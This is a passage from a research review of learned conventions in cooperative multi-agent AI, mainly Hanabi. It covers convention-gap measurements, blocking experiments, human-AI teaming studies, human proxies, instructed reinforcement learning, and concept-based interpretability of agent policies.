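| A colour hint had just touched a different card | 0.4% | 0.3% (+13.7) | 2.6% (+61.3) |
| A number hint had just touched a different card | 0.9% | 0.2% (+10.3) | 1.3% (+41.1) |

Three quarters of level 5's gap comes from the first row. Cards it played straight after a colour hint had a predicted failure rate of 41% but failed only 0.8% of the time. The agents had mostly learned the opening example's convention, that a colour hint means "play this card". People had almost exactly the same gap in this situation.

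Such broad categories can hide a convention. Fukushima and Puphal also sorted plays into about a hundred finer categories, using details such as the partner's last move, the card's history of hints and its position in the hand. They defined the categories on half of the games and measured the gaps on the other half. Level 5's largest gaps, about 62 points, were on cards of known colour but unknown number that it had held for at least a turn before playing them. These plays fall in the third row of the broad table, where the average is only 6.4. Level 5's convention depended on the information it had about the card rather than how recently it had received the hint.

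The gap also changed during a game. At level 5, it was 6.8 points in the first five turns, peaked at 36.7 in the middle, and fell to about 5 near the end. The agent's failure rate hardly changed, so the gap peaked because the agent played cards that looked riskier. People followed a similar pattern, but their gap was larger than the agent's at the beginning and near the end.

### Hints that point to another card

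People and agents differ most clearly in what Fukushima and Puphal call *indirect reference*, where a hint touches one card but leads the player to play another. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had ever touched, right after a colour hint to a different card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, which fits the finesse.

Level 5 almost never made such plays, and when it played an untouched card after a hint to another card, its gap was only 2.5 points. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL may be unable to build up to this kind of hint, because each level starts from a fixed policy in which a hint about one card gives little information about the others. They didn't test this by changing the training. Their explanation fits the earlier finding that a level 5 agent usually failed to complete a finesse.

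More steps of reasoning don't seem to explain the difference. When Fukushima and Puphal modeled human play as a mixture of the five levels, the best fit used the greatest depth of reasoning they allowed and still fell short. In 16 of 20 categories, the human gap was probably larger than that of any level. In the rest, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2, but this is partly because the comparison leaves out the situations in which the human gap exceeded every level's.

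A second collection of human games gave nearly the same results. Its gap was 27.6 points, and its gaps across the categories correlated at 0.97 with those in the first collection. The gap for indirect hints was again large. The two collections share no games, but they come from the same website and community, and some players may appear in both. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the replication does not show that people who learned Hanabi elsewhere play this way.

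Agents that imitate people may miss these rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained an agent on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level 5 partner. When the agent played its newest card after a colour hint, its gap was about 60 points, much like level 5's. But its gap for indirect colour hints was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. The human proxies in the coordination challenge learned from nearly 150,000 games and then trained further, so they may have kept more of these conventions, but Fukushima and Puphal did not measure those proxies.

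### Blocking conventions

A large gap shows where agents succeed more often than literal information predicts, but not how much the team would lose without those plays. To measure that loss, Fukushima and Puphal blocked certain plays by level 5 agents. Whenever an agent's greedy action was to play a card in the chosen category, the agent took its next-best action instead. They didn't retrain the network, and they used the same 1,000 decks in every condition.

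Blocking any common play lowers the score, whatever the play means. The control experiment therefore blocked plays at random, at rates matched to the targeted blocks. These *frequency-matched random masks* measure how much general disruption lowers the score, and any further loss from the targeted blocks can be attributed to the convention.

They chose the eight categories that contributed most to the gap. A category's contribution is its share of plays times the gap on those plays.

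| Plays blocked | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Largest contributor alone | −0.39 |
| Second-largest alone | −0.36 |
| Both together | −1.11 |
| Sum of the eight single blocks | −0.77 |
| All eight together | −1.84 |

The largest contributor accounted for one play in eight and had a gap of 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 was too small to distinguish from zero. No other single block clearly lowered the score more than random blocking did, and one lowered it less.

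Blocking all eight categories together caused more than twice the combined loss from blocking each one alone. Fukushima and Puphal explain this by *rerouting*, in which the agents convey the same meaning through plays that are still allowed. When they blocked only the largest contributor, agents more often waited a turn and then played the card knowing only its colour. These delayed plays rose from 1.5% to 5.9% of all plays. When they blocked all eight, delayed plays rose to 16.3% and still had a gap of 53 points.

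The change in the agents' plays is good evidence of rerouting, but the score comparison is less certain. It uses total points lost, without subtracting the loss from random blocking, and none of the random controls blocked as many plays as the joint block did. A linear extrapolation from the controls suggests that random disruption would account for about 1.0 of the 1.84 points lost, leaving 0.8 for the conventions. After the same subtraction, the losses from the eight single blocks add up to roughly zero. But if random blocking does disproportionately more harm at high rates, part of the 0.8 is also disruption.

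Fukushima and Puphal also tested two broader blocks. When they stopped agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint to it, the score fell by 2.0 points. The agents rerouted by playing many of the same cards a turn later, and failed no more often than before. When they stopped agents from ever playing a card known only by colour hints, the score fell by 5.8 points and the gap shrank from 21.3 to 3.5.

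These losses apply to a fixed pair of agents that suddenly can't make some of their usual moves. Agents retrained under the same restrictions would probably lose less. The method also can't measure how much indirect hints help, because the agents use them too rarely for blocking them to matter.

### Explaining a policy one convention at a time

This pair of agents depends on the colour convention but can express it in several ways. Testing these categories one by one would therefore give the false impression that none of them mattered much, while ranking them by their contribution to the gap might make the top one look essential when it isn't.

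Part of the problem is deciding what counts as one convention. "Play the card now" and "play the card next turn" are separate categories in the data, but both can follow from the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card. Blocking the first category leaves that rule in place. Treating every category as a separate convention therefore makes the policy look more complicated than it is, and makes each part look more dispensable than it is.

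Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer, a part of the network that combines information from different words, can cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that removing a component may then have little effect even if the intact network relies on it. It adds that the compensation is usually incomplete, so the most important components still tend to stand out. This is less reassuring for the Hanabi agents, because blocking even the largest contributor hurt performance hardly more than random blocking did.

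Testing plays in groups avoids this mistake, but there are soon too many groups to test. Eight categories can form 255 groups, and level 5 has 105 categories. A more practical approach is to block one category, see which other plays become more common, and then block those as well. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work on language models that finds backup components in a similar way, by removing the main components and then measuring how much more the others matter. Each round needs a random control that blocks just as many plays, or the analyst may mistake general disruption for the loss of a convention.

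## What human teammates can read in an agent's play

An agent that scores well with other agents may still confuse people. Experiments with human partners can measure the team's score, how well a person predicts the agent's actions, and how well the person feels they understand the agent. One of these can be high while another is low. For example, a player may feel they understand a partner and still predict its moves wrongly, or a team may score well while the person has little idea what the agent is doing.

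### Similar scores, different opinions

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared two AI partners for people in two-player games. SmartBot follows hand-written rules and averages 23.0 points with a copy of itself. The other, a learned Other-Play agent, averages 24.1. The researchers expected people to score more with the learned agent because it was trained to cooperate with strangers. They also expected people to prefer it because, as one of them, Ross Allen, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, "generally we'll like something better if we do well".

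Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them which agent was which. After every game they rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale, including "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants' opinions did. On average, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable and the better Hanabi player. Only the question about mental workload showed no clear preference.

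The 19 players who put their own experience above 5 rated the learned Other-Play agent much lower than SmartBot, both for teamwork and for how well they understood its intentions. The ten who put their experience at 5 or below gave the two agents similar ratings after each game.

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far higher with the Other-Play agent. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

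### How a score can hide a misunderstanding

The study could have missed a real difference between the two kinds of team, because each person played only three games per agent and one person's two totals differed by 57 points. But higher scores with SmartBot can't explain the preference for it, since four of the five people whose totals differed most had scored more with the Other-Play agent.

A Hanabi score counts the cards on the table at the end, regardless of how they got there. Suppose Ann gives her partner a hint about a playable green 2, and her partner discards it. The team may lose no points if the other green 2 turns up later, but Ann has still seen her partner waste a good hint. One participant complained of the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people found this agent undemanding only because they had given up trying to coordinate with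 it.

Participants' ratings were also only loosely related to the scores. Their ratings of the team's play correlated with its score at about 0.28, so the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score.

Siu and colleagues point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners who have also trained to cooperate with strangers. Human players instead tend to agree on conventions before a game and discuss misunderstandings afterwards. Experts also decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which helps little when a partner's moves fit no familiar pattern. As support, Siu and colleagues note that experience correlated significantly with the score only in games with SmartBot. This is weak evidence because the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, are too close to show that experience mattered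 more with one agent than the other.

The study tested only one agent of each kind, so it can't show whether people dislike learned agents in general or only this agent's conventions. It also measured understanding and predictability only through ratings, without asking participants to say what a hint meant or what the agent would do next.

### Choosing hints by what the person will do

Other researchers have built agents that consider how a person will interpret a hint. Liang and colleagues (2019) based theirs on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which let a listener assume that a speaker is being relevant and informative. According to Fukushima and colleagues, 41% of the people who played with this agent took it for a human, compared with 24% for an entropy-based baseline agent. The study collected 246 completed surveys, and Siu and colleagues note that this difference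 was its only significant survey result. They also note that people averaged about 15 points with the agent. An agent may seem human even when people don't understand its hints, since they may attribute a confusing hint to human error.

In 2017, Eger and colleagues tested three rule-based agents with people:

- **Outer** looks for a playable card in the person's hand and names its colour or number at random, leaving out anything it has already named.
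- **Intentional** first decides what the person should do with each card: play it, discard it or keep it. It then gives the hint most likely to produce those actions and rejects any hint that it expects to cause a wrong play or discard.
- **Full** chooses hints in the same way and also assumes that the person does. When it receives a hint, it plays a card the hint touched if that card could be playable.

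Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed these games in 2026 to measure the convention gap. The data cover 15,472 plays by 228 people, and the program chose the agent at random for each game.

| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted from literal information | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| Failures observed | 14.4% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Failures if people had played the literally safest card | 22.5% | 23.0% | 35.8% |
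| Share of hinted cards that were playable | 57.4% | 59.3% | 43.5% |
| Failures when people played a card right after a hint | 7.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

People took similar literal risks with all three partners, but they failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand than the other agents' hints did (39% against about 36%), but they pointed less often at cards that were ready to play. A person who took one of Outer's hints as an invitation to play was therefore more often wrong.

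The difference also appeared within individual participants. Of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger convention gap with Intentional. Two participants accounted for more than half of all plays, but excluding them hardly changes the comparison between agents.

People could have got these results without working out how the agents choose their hints. A person who always played the most recently hinted card would have failed 17.2% of the time with Full and 19.8% with Intentional, only two or three points more than people did. The hints were legible because the designers had correctly guessed how people would respond, and the agents chose hints that gave good results when people followed a habit they probably already had.

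People did worse with cards that no hint had touched. When they played these cards with one of the agents as their partner, the plays failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. In games between two people, such plays failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. People seem not to have considered why the agent had not hinted at those cards.

Of the three agents, only Full took risks based on a person's hints. Its plays were predicted to fail 32.3% of the time but failed 15.4% of the time, so people's choices of hint carried extra information. The other two agents almost never played a card they weren't sure of. This caution may have helped, because Intentional had the highest average score of the three, 12.1 under the published rules. Outer averaged 2.9.

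### Building a stand-in for people

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use human proxies instead. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides two standard proxies for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, all played by people using the H-Group's conventions.

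In the first of two training stages, called *behavioural cloning*, a recurrent network learns to predict the human player's next action from everything that player has seen. The clones do badly in positions that are rare in the records. The three-player clones lost all their lives in about 70% of games with one another.

In the second stage, the clone practises with copies of itself using independent PPO (IPPO). Training minimises

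(1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_IPPO is the ordinary training loss, which rewards good scores, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone's action probabilities and the proxy's. A larger λ keeps the proxy closer to the original clone. This stage raised two-player scores by 3 to 4 points, to about 22.8, and three-player scores by about 15, to about 21. After this training, the proxies lost fewer than 1 game in 200.

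Several checks suggest that the proxies still play much as people do. In games they had not seen, the two-player proxies' top choice matched the human action 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones' top choice did. The human action was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also give hints about as often as people do, and have about as much information about the cards they play.

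Researchers who enter the challenge may train on 3,079 released games but can't download the proxies. They register for a single test of 1,000 games over the internet, which stops them from tuning an agent to the proxies. A separate test asks the agent to predict human moves. The table gives the initial two-player results, where lower prediction loss is better.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
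|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | Off-belief learning, no human games | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Practised with a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | Practised with 36 self-play agents at four stages of training | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | Self-play with relabelled colours | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Clone with further training | The proxies' method, on the released games | 12.76 | 0.96 |
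| IPPO | Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Copied the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Predicting people and cooperating with them are different skills. The plain clone was the best predictor in the table but had the lowest score. The agent trained as a best response to a clone scored over 17 points more, but was among the worst predictors. It had learned moves that work well with a human-like partner, which are not always the moves a person would make.

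More human data would probably help. A best response to a clone of the *full* dataset averaged 22.59, almost what the proxies score with each other.

The challenge also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. In two-player games it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group's conventions. Its median score was zero in both cases, so it lost at least half its games outright. With the conventions, the games it didn't lose must have averaged about 20 points or more. In three-player games it averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it, slightly above every other baseline, but those baselines did not include OBL. These averages come from only 100 games each, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

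### What a proxy can miss

The proxies represent one community of players, so an agent that suits them may not suit someone who learned Hanabi at home and may never have heard of the H-Group. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, and none scored below 13. If the full dataset is similar, the proxies had few examples of how people behave when a game is going badly, which is when misunderstandings matter most.

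A proxy doesn't learn from one game to the next. It can react to a partner's unusual moves within a game, because its network takes the game's whole history as input, but it starts the next game with the same policy. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, scores rose between the first set of games and the second, probably because people were adapting. Unlike a proxy, people also get annoyed and stop trying, and they can report which agent they prefer, as the participants did when they favored SmartBot.

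Results can depend on the choice of proxy. The same level 4 OBL agents scored 1.3 points less in the later tests by Chirra and colleagues, although the proxies used there scored about a point higher with one another. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* states that its proxies still need a final validation in games with real people. The one rough comparison available is encouraging. Other-Play beat ordinary self-play with these proxies, as it had with board game club members in the first Other-Play study, although the agents were different.

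### Telling the agent which convention to learn

Instead of hoping that training will find a convention people use, a designer can name one. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, do this with an instruction in plain English. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the partner's last move, and judges which actions would fit. The learning agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

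Q(h, a) + λ · log p_LM(a)

where Q is the usual estimate of future reward after history h, p_LM is the probability the language model gives to the action, and λ sets how much the instruction counts.

In Hanabi, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should take each action and recorded each answer as 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A softmax with scale β turned these answers into probabilities, so the bonus for a "yes" action over a "no" action is always λβ. If λβ were 0.2, the agent would choose a "no" action over a "yes" action only if it expected the "no" action to earn over 0.2 points more. The instruction therefore mainly affects choices between actions that are about equally good, which is where arbitrary conventions arise. The bonus affects which action the agent picks but doesn't count as reward, and the researchers reduce λ during training.

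The first test of the method was a small game. Alice sees which of five balls gain a point and which lose one, and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob, who can't see the values, picks a ball or quits. Ordinary Q-learning finds codes that earn the maximum score but make no sense to an outsider. With the instruction that Bob should select the same number as his partner, the agents in all ten runs learned that Bob should take the ball Alice names and quit when she repeats a number. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, so the agents learned that part from the rewards.

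In Hanabi, one instruction was to play cards that the agent's partner identified by colour, and another was to play cards identified by number. The agents followed their instructions closely and scored almost as well in self-play as agents without instructions. Q-learning averaged 23.96 points without an instruction, 23.78 with the colour instruction and 23.92 with the number instruction. With PPO, the instructions lowered the score by at most 0.15 points.

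Ten people then played one game under each of three conditions. The two instructed agents were Q-learning agents. Each person played with one without seeing its instruction and with the other after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without an instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person had not read the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
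| Instructed agent, person had read the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The agents in the last two rows had the same policies, so the gain of almost 11 points came from what the people knew. Using a convention that is easy to describe did not help by itself, because people had to know which of two sensible conventions the agent was using and had little chance to find out in only one game. Those who had read the instruction also found the agent easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy.

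Participants did not receive a short description of the ordinary Q-learning agent's habits, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required special training. That agent used both colours and numbers to mark playable cards, so its habits would be harder to describe in a sentence. Instructed training may be valuable mainly because it produces an agent whose habits fit a short description.

### Adding conventions to the list of moves

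In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) add human conventions to the game's list of actions. Each convention has a condition for starting it, a rule that turns the start into an ordinary move, a condition for completing it and a rule for the completing move.

For example, under one convention, a hint that touches several cards refers to the newest. When Ben's newest card is a playable red 1 and he also holds another red card, Ann's options include "start this convention". If she selects it, the program gives Ben the hint "red". Ben sees only the hint, but it meets the condition for completing the convention, so his options include "complete this convention", which would play his newest card. He may still choose something else. The agents therefore have to learn when to use each convention, but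 not what it means.

The researchers added basic H-Group conventions to Rainbow, a form of Q-learning without long-term memory. The cross-play scores are for the best-performing combination of agents from ten runs, so they are probably higher than the average over all pairings.

| Players | Rainbow, self-play | With conventions, self-play | With conventions, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
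| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

The conventions did not hurt self-play performance, and they improved it considerably with more than two players. Training was also much faster, by a factor of about ten with five players. The agents still scored well below the best self-play teams, which Bredell and colleagues attribute partly to Rainbow's lack of memory, which kept the agents from learning some conventions that help only many turns later.

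The gain in cross-play is less certain, because it depends on which version of Rainbow one starts from. The paper compares its two-player score of 17.02 with 2.91 for ordinary Rainbow agents. But Canaan and colleagues trained Rainbow agents that scored above 17.02 with agents from other runs, without any added conventions.

No people played with these agents. Someone who knows the H-Group's conventions should find the agents' hints familiar. But about 30% of the time the agents chose an ordinary action instead of a convention, and nothing in the training makes those actions easy to interpret.

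### Testing whether people can predict an agent

The studies differ in which of the three outcomes they measured.

| Study | Team score | Prediction | Feeling of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot and Other-Play, 29 people | Yes | No | Ratings |
| Grice-based agent, 246 surveys | Yes | No | Survey, including whether the partner seemed human |
| Full, Intentional and Outer, as reanalysed | Yes | Indirectly, from failed plays | No |
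| Instructed agents, 10 people | Yes | No | Ratings |
| Human proxies | Yes, with proxies | Agents predicted people | No |

The failed plays in the Eger games come closest to testing what people could understand, because a person who misunderstands a hint tends to play the wrong card. But the number of failed plays also depends on how cautious the person is and how useful the hints are.

Recent studies still rely mainly on questionnaires. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) notes that little empirical work has examined how an agent's predictability affects team results, or has used anything other than surveys to test whether people prefer predictable agents. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) developed two questionnaires in three studies with 409 people. One of the studies used a cooperative card game. One questionnaire covers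 qualities such as a partner's apparent reliability and how clear it makes its intentions. Both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones, but they are designed to record how cooperation feels to the person.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three learned agents and rated each one's predictability and teamwork. Teams with the paper's new agent averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for teams with the other two, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it first. Score and preference agreed here, perhaps because the score difference was large enough to notice. People can strongly prefer one learned agent to another, so the dislike of the Other-Play agent need not extend to all learned agents. But people who rated an agent as highly predictable may not have been able to predict its moves.

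Any of these experiments could easily add a direct test. The program could pause before some of the agent's turns and ask the person how likely each move is. The prediction loss from the proxy challenge could score these answers, with the person now predicting the agent. A useful baseline would be a guess based only on how often the agent makes each kind of move. To test whether hints are legible, the program could also pause after a hint and ask how likely each of the person's cards is to be playable. Comparing the answers with the real cards, and with what the hint literally reveals, would show how much of the agent's meaning the person understood.

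## What an analyst can learn from a policy's network or code

Suppose a Hanabi agent hints green whenever its partner's green card is ready to play. The partner only needs to know this rule, but an analyst also wants to know how the agent chooses the hint. The agent may compare the card with the green stack, or it may rely on something that usually correlates with playability, such as the stage of the game. A partner can't tell the two methods apart while they produce the same hints, but they may produce different ones in an unusual position.

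Inferring a program's rule from its behaviour is difficult. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models watch a hidden program play games, design opponents to test it, and then write a program meant to behave the same way. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behaviour between a random policy and the hidden program. Even a perfect imitation might compute its moves differently.

A policy can be legible to a partner even when its internal workings are opaque. Chirra and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Hanabi in line with the H-Group's conventions. The Will-Hanabi bot, which follows those conventions, averages 21.97 points when paired with this network and 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself. The bot can clearly use the network's hints, but the network's weights don't contain conventions in a form a person could read.

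A policy's code can be easy to read without showing how well the policy will work with a partner, because that also depends on the partner's rules. Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a program for a cooking game in which one cook sees the order and places markers on counters to tell the other what to make. With a copy of itself, the program scored 180 in each of 1,024 games. The model then wrote other partners to test it with. Some could not interpret a signal made of two markers. Another, which signalled by the *number* of markers, was incompatible with the program and remained so after the model added a rule for switching signals when the partner seemed confused. A later rule, which limited deliveries made without any signal, lowered the score with a different partner from 165 to 153. The model found these problems only by running the programs together.

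### Networks that act on named concepts

One way to make a network easier to inspect is to make it express what it has noticed in terms that people chose. Two works from 2023 brought this idea from image classification to multi-agent learning. The method has five steps:

1. The designer lists some concepts, such as a teammate's position or the opponents' strategy, and writes code that extracts their true values from the game.
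2. The first part of the network turns each observation into an estimate of every concept.
3. The second part chooses an action from these estimates.
4. Training minimises L_RL + λ · L_C, where L_RL is the usual loss for playing badly, L_C is the error in the concept estimates, and λ sets how much that error counts.
5. Afterwards, an analyst can read the estimates during play, or overwrite one and see what the agent does differently.

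*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) tested such policies in a game of tag. The learned agents defend a goal against attackers that follow fixed strategies. The concepts are whether an attacker is close enough to tag, which attacker to pursue, whether the attackers are coming from the left, from the right or at random, and the angle and distance to each attacker.

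A *hard* network acts only on these concepts. A *soft* network has only the first three, plus a *residual* layer that passes on other, unlabeled information. The table shows how often the defenders won. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced wrong estimates with the true values at every step.

| Game | No concepts | Soft | Soft, corrected | Hard | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
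| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32% | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 95% |

Adding concepts greatly improved the results in simulation, but this doesn't mean that transparency makes agents play better. The concept labels gave the networks extra information to learn from, and the network without concepts was a weak baseline. On the real robots, that network drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the attackers did.

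A layer that people can read and correct proved useful in the robot games. The hard network won only 25% of its 20 games, but correcting its estimates raised this to 95%. Its errors on the robots therefore came mostly from its estimates of the game, and the part that chose actions still worked. An analyst would have had trouble locating the fault in an ordinary network.

Overwriting the defenders' concepts also changed their behaviour in sensible ways. The defenders moved left when Zabounidis and colleagues set the concepts to indicate that the attackers were coming from the left, and tagged far more often when the concepts indicated that an attacker was in range.

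### Finding out which teammates matter

In the doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) used the same kind of network to study how agents depend on each other. In one cooking game, where each side of the kitchen has a full set of supplies, some pairs learned to divide the work, while others cooked separately. Both approaches can succeed, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. When Grupen overwrote all the agents' estimates about their teammates, the reward collapsed for a pair that divided the work and stayed the same for a pair that cooked separately.

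If an analyst overwrites an agent's estimates about *itself* and the team does as well as before, the agent was probably contributing nothing. In the clearest case, one agent had stood still for the whole game while its partner did the cooking.

When Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time, the reward fell only for the direction the teammate was facing. It fell even when the replacement was a value the agent often saw, so an unfamiliar input does not seem to explain the drop. New agents trained without the direction concept came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. The agents evidently needed some cue from their teammate, but more than one cue could work. Similarly, the Hanabi agents in the blocking experiments could express one convention through several kinds of play.

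These tests show which information an agent depends on, but not how the agent interprets it. An agent might take a teammate facing the pot to mean "I am about to collect the soup" or "stay out of my way", and overwriting the teammate's direction would hurt the team either way.

An intervention can also suggest a relationship that isn't there. In Clean Up, a game where agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river, agent 1 watched agent 4, which cleaned the river, to decide when to go for the apples. Without that information, agent 1 ran into agent 2. The rewards of agents 1 and 2 therefore rose and fell together under intervention, which made the two seem to be coordinating. Grupen found the actual relationship by comparing the effects of interventions on every concept of every agent.

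The agents with concepts performed as well as ordinary PPO agents when λ was 0.5 or lower. Their scores fell when λ was above 0.75. At 5 and above, scores dropped to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen, because the agents learned to describe the game without learning to play it.

### Does the action depend only on the named concepts?

A soft network bypasses its concepts through the residual layer. In two-against-two tag, a network with only the first three concepts won 23% of games. Adding the residual layer raised this to 51% on average, although the result varied widely between training runs. An analyst who read only the concepts would have missed much of what the network used.

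Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of the residual layer by removing correlations between the layer and the concepts. They removed the correlations only partially because removing them fully made training unstable. Even full removal would eliminate only linear relationships, and a neural network can also use nonlinear ones.

A hard network has no such bypass, but its estimates can still carry hidden information, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose a network estimates a 90% chance that the pot is full when its teammate is nearby and 93% when the teammate is far away. Both estimates are accurate enough to avoid a large penalty, and the second part of the network could learn to use the difference to tell whether the teammate is nearby.

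To test for leakage, Grupen replaced all the concept estimates in Clean Up with the true values, which removes any extra information encoded in them. The reward fell slightly. This suggests a little leakage, though the reward may have fallen because the later layers were trained on uncertain estimates. The result is reassuring for this game, but another set of concepts could omit something important, which would make the network more likely to encode it in the estimates.

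An accurate estimate may also have little effect on how often a network wins. A hard tag network with only angles and distances won 80% of its games, compared with 83% for one with all five concepts. Estimating the attackers' strategy therefore added little to the win rate, even though overwriting that estimate changed how the defenders moved.

Even without leakage, concepts would make only one layer of the network readable. An ordinary neural network still turns the concepts into actions, and Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts don't make decisions fully transparent. The designer also has to think of the right concepts beforehand. In Hanabi, a concept for "my second card is playable" would reveal a code in which red hints point to that card, because the estimate would jump after every red hint. A code about something the designer had not listed would be harder to notice.

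### Examining a network after training

Other methods can examine a network that nobody designed to be readable. They analyze its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation.

A **probe** is a simple model trained to predict a fact from the network's activations, such as whether the agent's second card is playable. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the agent may not be using it.

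**Activation patching** tests whether an agent uses information encoded in its activations. In Hanabi, an analyst could run a network on the same position after a red hint and after a white hint, then copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the agent now plays the card that the red hint would have indicated, those activations carry the meaning that the convention gives the hint.

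A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Analysts hope each feature will match something people can name. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that a named feature is scientifically useful only if an intervention confirms its role.

Most applications of these methods to multi-agent policies are still proposals. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) suggest using them to identify agents with similar roles, decode learned messages and steer groups towards cooperation. They call existing interpretability work in the field "anecdotal" and warn that the methods can produce convincing but false explanations.

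In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for a model of the partner inside a recurrent network. They trained the network to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The network could assign jobs to its partner, but it received no information about the partner's speed and no reward for estimating it.

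The next test used probes to estimate both speeds from the network's memory while it played with 46 different partners. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than chance, but they improved as the network observed more of its partner. They were most accurate when the network had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much less accurate when it couldn't assign them. The network seems to learn more about its partner when it can use the information.

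The probes alone don't show that the network uses these estimates. Part of their success might come from the job assignments, because a probe could infer that a partner is good at serving if the network always sends them to serve soup. But partners spent more time on the job they were faster at, which suggests that the network does use what it learns. These estimates model a partner's ability, which is simpler than a convention because speed affects the game in the same way whoever the partner is, while the meaning of a red hint depends on the partner's policy.

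Some agents make explicit predictions, which are easier to check. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) has an Overcooked agent predict the next state of the kitchen, then infers from that prediction where the agent expects its partner to move. Comparing the expected move with the actual one measures how well the agent anticipates its partner. However, a correct prediction doesn't show that the agent used it to choose its own action.

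Sparse autoencoders have so far been more useful for studying what agents write than how they compute it. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game with negotiation. They then passed its game transcripts through a different language model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more or less common during training. These features describe changes in the player's behaviour, such as asking more questions to gather intelligence or adopting the persona of Napoleon, rather than the computation inside the player.

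Yan and colleagues also checked whether these descriptions were useful. Three developers of the game environment rated hypotheses about how the player had changed. They gave the highest ratings to hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the games, calling 90% of them helpful. But only 3 of those 14 hypotheses made another language model significantly more accurate at judging which of two passages came from later in training. Of the 29 hypotheses based on groups of related features, 26 helped. A further study with people found that explanations can seem helpful but make understanding worse. Analysts, like human teammates, can therefore overestimate how well they understand an agent.

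### Policies written as programs

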